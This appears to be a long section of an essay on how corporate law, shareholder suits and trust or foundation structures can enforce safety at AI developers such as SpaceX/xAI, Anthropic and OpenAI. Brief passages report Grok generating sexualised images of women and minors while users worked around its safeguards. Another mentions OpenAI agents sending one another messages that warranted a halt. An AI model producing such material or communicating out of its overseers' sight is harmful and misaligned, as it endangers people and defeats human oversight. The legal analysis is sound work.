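Tesla's shareholders may sue again in Texas, but in May 2025 Tesla began requiring shareholders to hold 3% of its stock, worth tens of billions of dollars, to bring a derivative suit. SB 29 applies such minimums to derivative suits filed after it took effect. The shareholders could argue that Delaware law, which has no minimum, should decide who may sue over events before Tesla moved to Texas. If they lose that argument, Delaware law would still govern the directors' duties in those events, but shareholders below the 3% minimum could not bring a derivative suit to enforce them.

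### SpaceX's legal terms

SpaceX, a Texas company, prepared its restrictions on shareholder suits before it sold shares to the public in June 2026. According to its draft prospectus, the company's bylaws send shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, which opened in 2024. If another court issues a final ruling refusing to transfer a case there, the case goes to private arbitration in Houston. If a court finds that arbitration can't be required either, the case goes to a federal court in Houston or, if that isn't possible, to the state courts of Harris County. Shareholders give up jury trials in all of these courts and may not sue as a class.

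An oversight suit would go to the Business Court. The law professor Mohsen Manesh, writing in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), argued that the arbitration terms are aimed instead at securities-fraud claims that normally only federal courts can hear. In his view, SpaceX reproduced most features of federal litigation but left out the class action.

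Delaware has allowed milder restrictions. The D&O Diary's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) notes that in 2020 the Delaware Supreme Court let companies require that some securities claims be brought in federal court. But Delaware's statute does not let a Delaware company use its bylaws to keep suits over directors' duties out of the state's courts.

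SpaceX's charter also has an exculpation clause much like Wrenmoor's, except that it protects officers even in derivative suits.

The 3% threshold is a far bigger obstacle. SpaceX estimated that a 3% stake would cost about $53 billion at the offering price. That is roughly 392 million shares, or 71% of the shares it planned to sell. Fortune (2026) reported objections from public pension officials in New York and California, who thought probably only Musk could meet the threshold. Shareholders can pool their stakes, so a few very large investors might reach 3% together. But such investors seldom bring derivative suits, and the pension funds that do bring them rarely own close to 3%.

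### What remains of an oversight claim over Grok

In December 2025, xAI let all users of the social network X generate images with its chatbot, Grok. Plaintiffs in a class action say Grok produced and spread hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images of women and minors, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The Jerusalem Post cites one research group's estimate of about 3 million sexualised images, and reports that Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage ones. xAI restricted the feature on January 8, 2026, and SpaceX took over xAI the following month.

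Oregon has since sued SpaceX and its affiliates, accusing them of misrepresenting Grok's safety features, and Virginia filed a similar suit the same day, as Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. The company replied that the people who made the images had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards, and that it had acted promptly to tighten them. On December 1, New Mexico sued Musk personally as well as the companies, alleging that they ignored staff warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

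On its merits, this could be a stronger oversight claim than most involving AI. Laws against child sexual abuse material and deceptive trade practices are binding, so directors could not dismiss a breach as a business risk. There were also public warnings. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in January demanding action. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that by April, SpaceX had said in its offering document that it could lose access to some markets because of official inquiries.

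But most of the images date from before SpaceX owned xAI, which was then a private Nevada company. With narrow exceptions, Texas lets shareholders sue only over events from when they held shares. Someone who bought SpaceX stock in June would therefore need evidence of later wrongdoing, such as directors reading that the new safeguards were failing and knowingly leaving Grok available in breach of the law. If the directors had honestly believed that managers were fixing the safeguards, the claim would probably fail in Delaware too.

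That evidence would be in SpaceX's files, and the company could refuse a records request if it reasonably expected a derivative suit to follow. Even a shareholder who got the evidence from a former employee would need the $53 billion stake to sue. SpaceX had set aside $354 million by August for litigation of all kinds, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The stake needed to sue is worth about 150 times that amount.

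SpaceX's directors still owe duties to the company, but Musk and the board he elects are the people most likely to enforce them, unless a court strikes down the share-ownership threshold for suing or several very large investors act together. State attorneys general can sue without owning shares. New Mexico's suit could even make Musk personally liable, though not for breaching a duty to shareholders.

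### Nuisance suits and predictability

Supporters of these rules want to address a real problem. A lawyer can find a client with 100 shares, sue over an unpopular decision and hope the company pays to settle. All shareholders bear the cost, including those who thought the decision was sensible. Dykema's *Corporate Law Overhaul* (2025) describes the threshold as a way to curb suits by holders of small stakes. In the Texas Legislature's analysis of SB 29, the bill's sponsor also promises investment and jobs.

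The other main argument is predictability. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) contrasts Texas's written rules with open-ended standards that judges apply case by case, and argues that treating SpaceX's terms only as a shareholder protection problem is incomplete. Directors can plan around a fixed threshold more easily than around a judge's view of their good faith. Investors also had notice of the terms. The National Law Review (2026) reports that SpaceX's shares rose 67% above the offering price within three trading sessions, although they had fallen more than 20% from that peak by June 23. Buyers may have disliked the terms but expected the company's growth to make up for them.

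SpaceX's own documents weaken the claim of predictability. The company called part of its legal position "untested", and its bylaws name three fallback forums in case courts reject its first choice. Delaware is also less risky for directors than its critics suggest. Judges there already dismiss weak oversight claims early, and the law firm Skadden presents the August 2026 Boeing ruling as proof that shareholders face a "daunting high hurdle".

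An ownership threshold, by contrast, stops both strong and weak claims because it doesn't depend on the evidence. It also becomes harder to meet as a company grows, so the AI developers whose failures could do the most damage get the most protection. Texas could have included a dollar alternative, as it did in its rule on shareholder proposals, which accepts $1 million of stock instead of 3%. A similar minimum for derivative suits would still have stopped Gusinsky, but a pension fund with a serious complaint could have met it.

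## What oversight suits recover, and whom they leave out

In April 2018 Karen Sbriglio, a Facebook shareholder, brought a derivative suit against Mark Zuckerberg and other directors over users' privacy. Pension funds later joined her and took the lead. The case was the first oversight claim against a big public company's directors to reach trial, and it ended a day after the trial began with a payment of $190 million.

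### From Cambridge Analytica to the courtroom

In 2012 Facebook settled a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, by accepting an order that required it to get users' permission before sharing their data (Insurance Journal, 2025). In March 2018 news reports revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of about 87 million users (PPC Land, *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for 190 million over privacy failures*). Most of these people had never dealt with the firm. A researcher's personality quiz had collected information from those who took it and from their Facebook friends. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle the FTC's claim that it had violated the 2012 order.

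The shareholders accused Zuckerberg and his chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, of knowingly letting the company violate the order, and other directors of failing to check whether it complied. They also alleged that the board had agreed to a bad deal with the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, and that he had sold stock before the scandal broke. The defendants answered that Facebook had built a privacy team and hired an outside firm to check its compliance. Meta blamed the fine on "Cambridge Analytica's studied deceit", according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* (2025).

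A government order addressed to one company by name is about as clear as positive law gets, so these shareholders avoided the problem that defeated SolarWinds' shareholders. They still needed more than seven years to reach trial. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) sets out the steps. The shareholders needed a separate trial to make Facebook hand over its books and records, and the company delivered the last of the 33,888 pages in May 2021. In May 2023 Laster, who then had the case, refused to dismiss the main claims. That ruling opened discovery, which brought in more than 9 million pages. The court also sanctioned Sandberg for failing to preserve emails, and four attempts at mediation failed.

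The trial opened before McCormick on July 16, 2025. The shareholders wanted the defendants to repay more than $8 billion in fines and other costs. Zuckerberg was due to testify, but the next morning both sides accepted a mediator's proposal. The court approved the settlement on April 7, 2026 (MLex, *Delaware court approves $190 million Facebook settlement with shareholders*, 2026).

If a pension fund sued Wrenmoor's directors in June 2027 and the case moved at the same pace, it would settle in September 2034, by which time Wrenmoor would have replaced the model in question many times.

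### Who paid

Under the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025), the defendants' insurers paid the entire sum through directors' and officers' liability policies, and neither Zuckerberg nor anyone else had to contribute. Insurers also paid Boeing's settlement and, according to The D&O Diary, the $240 million cash part of a settlement over fake customer accounts at the bank Wells Fargo.

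Delaware law lets a company cover its directors' legal costs in a derivative suit, but generally not the settlement itself, because the company would be paying itself. The company can instead buy insurance that covers the settlement. These policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but only once a court has finally established it. A director who settles therefore stays insured, while one who loses in court on a finding of bad faith may have to pay personally. Shareholders also have a reason to settle, since it is easier to collect from an insurer than from individual directors.

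The $190 million settlement was 2.4% of the $8 billion claimed and 3.8% of the FTC fine. In late 2025, Meta took in $190 million in revenue about every eight hours. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of the settlement and $4.8 million in expenses. If the court granted all of it, Meta would keep about $128 million. The agreement also left the defendants free to ask Meta to cover their legal costs. Zuckerberg owned 13.5% of Meta's equity, so his indirect share of the $128 million would be about $17 million, though the payment settled claims against him.

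A strong claim could have settled for about $190 million. The defendants' insurers were funding the settlement, and policy limits cap what insurers will pay. The shareholders' lawyers also had reason to settle, because they would probably have earned nothing from a loss after seven years of work. The settlement's share of the $8 billion at stake, about 2.4%, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the shareholders' chances of winning.

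Meta also agreed to four changes in how it is run:

- A board committee will receive summaries of privacy problems every quarter, and employees can report suspected violations anonymously.
- Directors will have their own code of conduct.
- Zuckerberg will no longer decide whether directors have conflicts of interest.
- The chief legal officer or a deputy must approve executives' plans for selling stock.

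Only the change to conflicts of interest reduces Zuckerberg's power. He had been ruling on the conflicts of people who were supposed to oversee him. He kept all his votes, though, so he can still replace them. Meta also agreed that the suit was a significant factor in its appointment of several independent directors since 2018. That may well be true, but lawyers who want a large fee have a reason to ask for such a statement, and a company that wants to end the case has little reason to refuse.

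### What a settlement leaves undecided

The defendants admitted nothing, and according to the notice to shareholders, the court "has made no findings". McCormick had to decide only whether the terms were fair, much as Allen did in *Caremark*. Nobody knows whether she would have found that any Facebook director acted in bad faith. The settlement is a private agreement that doesn't bind later judges, and the directors didn't pay it, so PPC Land is wrong to conclude that it sets a precedent for holding technology directors financially accountable.

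The settlement prevents Meta and all its shareholders from bringing another derivative suit over the same events. It does not affect the claims of investors who say they lost money on their own shares, including a class action in a California federal court. Laster's refusal to dismiss the case also stands. An AI developer's directors can learn more from that ruling than from the settlement, because it means a claim of knowingly ignoring a regulator's order can reach trial even against a founder who controls the votes.

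Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* reports that the doctrine's outer limits remain unknown. A judgment may instead come from the case against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted in early April that the directors would very probably win, although their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court.

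In *Oversizing Caremark*, law professor Shiman (2025) argues from a study of oversight litigation that the duty's supposed revival is "more rhetoric than reality". He finds that it has changed how boards behave, but that Delaware courts rarely impose liability under it. If he is right, much of the duty's practical effect comes from directors overestimating their risk of liability. That fear may still produce good safety committees, at least until lawyers tell directors how low the risk is. It is less likely to influence a founder who has already been through such a suit and paid nothing.

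### Why people harmed by a product get nothing

A derivative suit enforces the company's own claim, so a court measures damages by what the company lost. Harm to Facebook's users counted only because the FTC fined Facebook for how it treated them. Users received none of the $190 million, which would have come to about $2.18 each if divided among 87 million users. They had to bring their own class action, which Meta agreed in 2022 to settle for $725 million.

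Governments can recover far more. In August 2026 a federal judge approved Meta's agreement to pay about $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states and several other jurisdictions that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict young people, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). That is about 90 times the privacy settlement. A sum that large is a serious cost to shareholders, which gives even directors who care only about the share price a reason to prevent the harm, but companies never pay for many of the harms they cause.

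Suppose Wrenmoor could earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model early. Its staff estimate a 1% chance that the early release will cause a disaster costing $100 billion. Wrenmoor would bear $5 billion of that in fines, settlements and lost customers. The other $95 billion would fall on people who can't prove that the model caused their losses, have no legal claim, or win judgments that Wrenmoor can't afford to pay.

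| | Wrenmoor | Everyone, including Wrenmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Earnings from early release | $200 million | $200 million |
| Expected result | Gain of $150 million | Loss of $800 million |

A board loyal only to shareholders gains by releasing the model and would lose only if the chance of disaster were above 4%, since 4% of $5 billion is $200 million. When everyone's gains and losses are counted, the limit is 0.2%. At any risk between those figures, the release makes Wrenmoor's shareholders richer on average but leaves the world as a whole poorer.

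The oversight duty doesn't close this gap. It leaves the decision to release to the board, as long as the release is lawful and the board considered it honestly. Even if a court found bad faith, a shareholder could recover at most Wrenmoor's $5 billion.

The example leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If early access to the model produced $1 billion of benefits for them, say through faster medical research, the release would be worth the risk on average. A board that counts only the company's money can therefore wait too long as well as release too early. It will make the right choice for everyone only when the company and everyone else happen to both gain or both lose overall from the release.

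### What narrows the gap

Damage to its reputation can make a disaster much more expensive for the company. If customers left Wrenmoor for good, its loss might reach $20 billion instead of $5 billion. The expected cost would then equal the $200 million gain, and early release would no longer be profitable. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so once a disaster is large enough to destroy the company, one ten times worse would cost them no more.

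Fines for breaking safety rules add little to a company's expected costs. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would cost Wrenmoor $60 million on revenue of $2 billion, and a 1% chance of paying that adds only $600,000 to the expected cost. A legal prohibition works better. If a statute bars Wrenmoor from releasing a model before an outside test, the directors can't weigh the penalty against the profit, because knowingly breaking the law is bad faith even when it is profitable.

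Shareholders' other investments also affect whether they favor early release. A fund that owns 5% of Wrenmoor would gain $7.5 million on average from the early release. Suppose it also owns 5% of every other large listed company, and that $40 billion of the outside harm would fall on those companies. Its expected loss on them would be $20 million, so it would rather wait. It would still have no financial reason to care about the remaining $55 billion, which would fall on individuals, governments and small firms.

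James McRitchie's failed suit against Meta relied on this kind of reasoning. As Laster summarised his theory, directors with most of their wealth in one company have a conflict of interest with investors who own many. Teague would fit that description. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that directors may still choose to reduce harm to outsiders. Wrenmoor's directors would need to do so without losing the support of Teague, who gains from the release and has no stake in the fund's other companies.

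### The suit to halt advanced AI

Outsiders can also ask a court to stop a company before it harms them. On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court in San Francisco. They want an order halting development of the most advanced models and ask for no damages.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general also used against OpenAI. The law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Private parties can use it to win court orders and the return of money taken from them, but only public officials can collect penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and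 letting AI systems improve themselves.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Platkin, Harrow, Whitmer and colleagues, 2026) begins with OpenAI's July break-in and then quotes executives' warnings, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a filing from that week in which Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. If so, victims of the worst disasters could not count on compensation even if they won in court, which is a good argument for acting beforehand.

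The nonprofits face serious obstacles. Since 2004, private parties have had to show that they lost money or property through the practice they challenge. California's highest court held in 2023 that an advocacy group can meet this test by diverting staff to respond to a threat, but the defendants will probably dispute whether these groups did. No statute bans the development of superintelligence, and an executive's fear about the future doesn't make today's work illegal. A judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry, especially since California's legislature chose to regulate it in SB 53. The nonprofits would have a better chance with a narrower order, such as one that stopped companies from testing agents without monitoring.

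As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. But the nonprofits don't need to own shares, prove bad faith or persuade a judge that five of nine directors are too close to a founder. A founder can't defeat the suit with votes or by moving the company to Texas. If a court declared a practice unlawful, directors who knowingly let it continue would be breaking the law, and shareholders would have a much stronger oversight claim against them.

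## Whether a public benefit charter or a trust makes safety enforceable

An ordinary board can release a model that makes its shareholders $150 million richer on average, even if society as a whole ends up $800 million poorer. The directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, must also weigh the harm to other people. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, and each has a separate body that chooses most or all of its directors.

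### What the statute asks of directors

A Delaware company becomes a public benefit corporation by naming at least one public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit. The company must also report its progress to shareholders at least every two years, using goals and measures the board chooses. It doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

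The statute sets no minimum weight for any of the three. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Suppose Wrenmoor were a public benefit corporation and its board had to decide whether to approve the early release, with its 1% chance of disaster. The directors could refuse because of the danger to outsiders, or approve because customers would benefit from having the model sooner. A shareholder who objected to the approval would have to show that no sensible person could agree with it.

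Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, note that managers of ordinary companies can get away with giving up profit for the public good if they do it modestly, subtly or occasionally. Managers of a public benefit corporation can do it openly, on a large scale and for years. This freedom protects a cautious board from shareholders who want more profit, but it doesn't force a reckless board to take more care.

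A July 2026 ruling widened this freedom. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, gave control to two of its largest lenders in a financing deal. Shareholders sued, alleging that the independent committee that evaluated the deal had breached its duties. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best price they can reasonably get. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule can't apply to a board that must also consider other people's interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) adds that the shareholders had not alleged enough to overcome the statute's protection for directors. Akerman, another law firm, thinks judges may still review such sales more closely than ordinary decisions. The ruling helps directors who accept less money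 for the sake of a mission, but not shareholders who think the directors have neglected it.

### Who can sue over the balance

Wrenmoor's directors would have to weigh the interests of hospital patients, but the patients still couldn't sue them, because the statute lets only shareholders enforce that duty. Those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%.

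*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily afford. A 2% stake in an unlisted company worth $500 billion would cost $10 billion.

A shareholder who won might still recover no money. Unless a director had a conflict of interest, failing to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation, so the usual exculpation clause in the charter rules out damages. A judge could still block a decision or order the board to reconsider it. The statute lets a company remove the directors' protection from damages by stating in its charter that a failure to balance does count as bad faith. A founder who wanted to bind her directors to the public benefit could start by adding that provision.

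The 2% rule covers suits to enforce the balance and does not mention suits over poor oversight, so someone with a single share could presumably still bring an oversight claim. If the directors knowingly let the company violate California's SB 53, that claim would be the same as at any other company. The case is harder if the danger is lawful but the directors ignored the safety purpose in their charter. A shareholder could argue that the charter is binding and that the directors consciously disregarded it. The directors would reply that this is really a complaint about the balance, which requires a larger stake and can't lead to damages. Their defence on the merits would be weaker if they had never considered safety, since the statute protects only informed decisions, but the bar on damages would probably still apply.

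### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that public benefit status lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. In 2023 the company set up a trust to elect some, and eventually most, of its directors. The trust has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the latest appointment in October.

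Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the same month, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | General shareholder matters and the election of the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes |
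| A | Public and other investors | The same matters as Class F, with the remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Unlike Teague, Anthropic's founders can't lose their majority when the company issues more shares, because the Class F share carries 50.1% no matter how many other shares exist. They could also keep that majority while owning very little of the company. Fried and Reiter put each founder's stake at slightly under 2% in February 2026, and Lichtenberg reports that each has pledged to give away 80% of it. If all seven do, they will own less than 3% together. They would then have less to gain from rushing out a model, but also less to lose if it caused a disaster.

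*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, quotes an early copy of the filing that described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But the founders' share elects only a minority of the board, so on paper the trust has more power than the founders over decisions about models.

The trustees have not always made full use of their power to elect a majority of the board. In April 2026 one of the four directors they had elected was Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president. By October she held a different seat, but one of the trust's four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. By leaving that seat empty, the trustees had given up their majority, since only three of the six remaining directors were theirs. Under the charter in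 force before the share sale, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is also a founder, could break a tie.

#### Who can overrule the trustees

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's legal advisers wrote that the original design let a supermajority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe". They said the required majority would grow over time but didn't give its size. The charter that loops examined in October contained no such power. It let shareholders convert the trust's share into an ordinary one, but only if the trust agreed. He concluded that the failsafe had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

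Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the trustees who are supposed to check them if the employees join the founders. If he is right, the failsafe no longer mainly protects investors. Fried and Reiter had expected a share sale to dilute the founders and make it harder for them to stop other investors from dismissing the trustees, but the founders received a share that nobody can dilute.

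Employees, especially those who joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, could make it hard for a founder to weaken the trust. But many also own stock, and Fried and Reiter cite a Harvard Law Review note that calls such employees "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the mission. In 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board.

The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg, but the trust's power has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. He also thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. This is a serious criticism because the trustees would have to choose directors who can judge whether a model is dangerous. Those directors would also face heavy commercial pressure. Mowshowitz estimates that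 Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

#### What the trustees know and owe

Fried and Reiter found that Anthropic's charter entitled the trust to five days' notice of certain major transactions, such as a merger, but not to a veto over them. Releasing a model is unlikely to count as such a transaction. The trust did receive safety reports under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, but a company can rewrite a policy more easily than a charter, and Anthropic has since replaced that policy.

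Shareholders would find it hard to hold the trustees responsible for missing a danger. Under Delaware's 2025 definition, Anthropic may have two controlling shareholders, since the founders' company has most of the votes and the trust elects most of the board. But in the eXp case, McCormick declined to impose oversight duties on controlling shareholders. The trustees also have duties under the trust agreement, and Anthropic's advisers wrote that shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough can enforce it. Because the trust is not a charity, state attorneys general do not supervise it as one.

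### OpenAI's foundation and its undertakings

Attorneys general have a much larger role at OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve such a change, and OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talking to them. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a different structure, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

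The Foundation started with 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints every director. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any year if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. Fried and Reiter think this power has "little bite", because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people it likes.

The attorneys general attached conditions, some of which OpenAI also wrote into its charter:

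- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation must keep a Safety and Security Committee, and the committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group.
- The committee can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits.
- Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent of its management.

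The first condition is much firmer than a duty to balance. If the minutes showed directors discussing lost sales before they voted on a safety question, a judge could find a breach without deciding whether the model was safe.

But the charter introduces that rule with the words "having considered the appropriate balance" of the usual three interests. Directors could therefore argue that a breach is only a failure to balance, for which they owe no damages. The mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity, is also vague. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured. A director could honestly believe that humanity gains from a risky model that speeds up medical research.

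The Foundation also has limited independence from the company. When the structure took effect, all but one of its directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on OpenAI Group's board too, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

The two attorneys general can apparently step in if the committee or the Foundation neglects the mission. Fried and Reiter doubted in May 2026 that the attorneys general would have the will, means or political clout to do so. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which shows the will to act, at least after a public disaster. A committee that quietly approves a dangerous release is harder to catch, because officials outside the company may not know there was any reason to object. Both attorneys general are also elected, and their successors may have other priorities.

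| Promise | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Both companies' directors will balance profit against the public benefit | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million of stock at a listed company if that is less |
| Trustees will elect most of Anthropic's directors | The trust, and large shareholders of long standing |
| OpenAI's directors will consider only the mission in safety decisions | The Foundation, by replacing them; the two attorneys general; possibly shareholders with 2% |
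| OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release | The Foundation and the two attorneys general |
| Both companies will follow their published safety frameworks | California's attorney general under SB 53; shareholders, through an oversight suit, if directors knowingly allow a breach |

### Ben & Jerry's and the removable guardian

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's are the only three companies they know of that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission.

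When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board, with nine of the eleven seats going to independent directors it couldn't remove. These directors were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. Unilever and the board kept their disagreements private for two decades.

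In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The independent directors objected to sales in territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Unilever's shares quickly lost almost $10 billion in value. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company.

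Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern in the failed attempt to fire Altman, after which some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers left. Most critics worry that guardians will give in to investors and do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, and that investors need a "kill switch" to remove the guardians.

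The evidence for this is thin. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever also published disappointing results around the time its shares fell, so the boycott cannot account for the whole loss. They disclose that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. With only three companies to study, it is hard to separate a flaw in the structure from the judgment of a few directors.

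The two failures also support a different conclusion, that the guardians had enough power to start a dispute but too little to win it. Ben & Jerry's directors got the opposite of what they wanted because Unilever could hand the Israeli business to Zinger despite their objections. OpenAI's directors failed because the staff and Microsoft could force them to back down. Stronger guardians might have cost investors more, but they would have been less likely to defeat their own purpose.

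*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counters that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If trustees can lose their positions over an unpopular decision, they may make only decisions shareholders would have accepted anyway.

Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, but argue that investors would be unlikely to use it when humanity was really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism. But people seldom agree beforehand about how dangerous a model is. In June 2026, a six-week halt to find out why OpenAI's agents were sending one another messages might well have looked like a waste of money. Investors acting in good faith could therefore dismiss the only people who had understood the danger.

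A kill switch weakens guardians less when it is harder to use. If shareholders need an 85% vote and two months to organise it, trustees can still hold back a model for six weeks, which may be long enough to repair it. If the founders and employees can act over a weekend, the trustees can hardly delay anything. Fried and Reiter argue that even guardians nobody can remove have a limited effect if only one or two developers have them, because rivals can take up the projects those developers abandon.

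### A release that the safety committee opposes

Suppose Wrenmoor has become a public benefit corporation. Its testers find that criminals could easily get around a new model's safeguard against hacking. The safety committee wants six weeks to fix the safeguard. Teague wants to release the model now, and neither the law nor Wrenmoor's safety framework forbids the release.

If Wrenmoor has Anthropic's structure, the safety committee is part of the company's board and the dispute goes to all seven directors. Teague holds the share with 50.1% of the votes, but can't use it to remove the four directors the trust elected. If those four support the committee, they win by one vote, and they could dismiss Teague as chief executive if she released the model anyway. To overrule them, she would have to persuade her employees to help override the trust. She might decide that such a public fight isn't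 worth six weeks of sales.

But if one of the four sides with Teague, the release goes ahead. The trustees could replace that director afterwards, though by then customers would be using the model. A pension fund with $2 million of stock could sue, but it would probably lose, because the directors heard the committee's objections and made an informed decision.

Under OpenAI's structure, the committee belongs to the foundation and can itself stop the release. Neither Teague nor a majority of Wrenmoor's directors can overrule it, and it doesn't have to show that the model breaks the framework. Teague could ask the foundation's board to replace the committee's members, but the board might have to justify that to two attorneys general. She could also threaten to leave and take the staff with her, as Altman's supporters did. If the committee gives in to such a threat, it has failed in its job,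 but the model still goes on sale unless an attorney general finds out and acts.

OpenAI's structure is better at stopping a particular release, if its committee is willing to object. Anthropic's needs four directors to agree, but trustees who don't work for the company or own its stock have the power to choose them. Neither structure gives outsiders a reliable way to act if the people inside stay silent.

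If Wrenmoor's published framework requires an outside test that nobody has carried out, SB 53 makes the release unlawful. Under either structure, directors who knowingly approve it face the same oversight claim as directors of an ordinary company. They can't defend the decision as a balancing of competing interests, because the statute doesn't let them weigh a legal duty against the profit from breaking it.

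## Reforms proposed for AI companies

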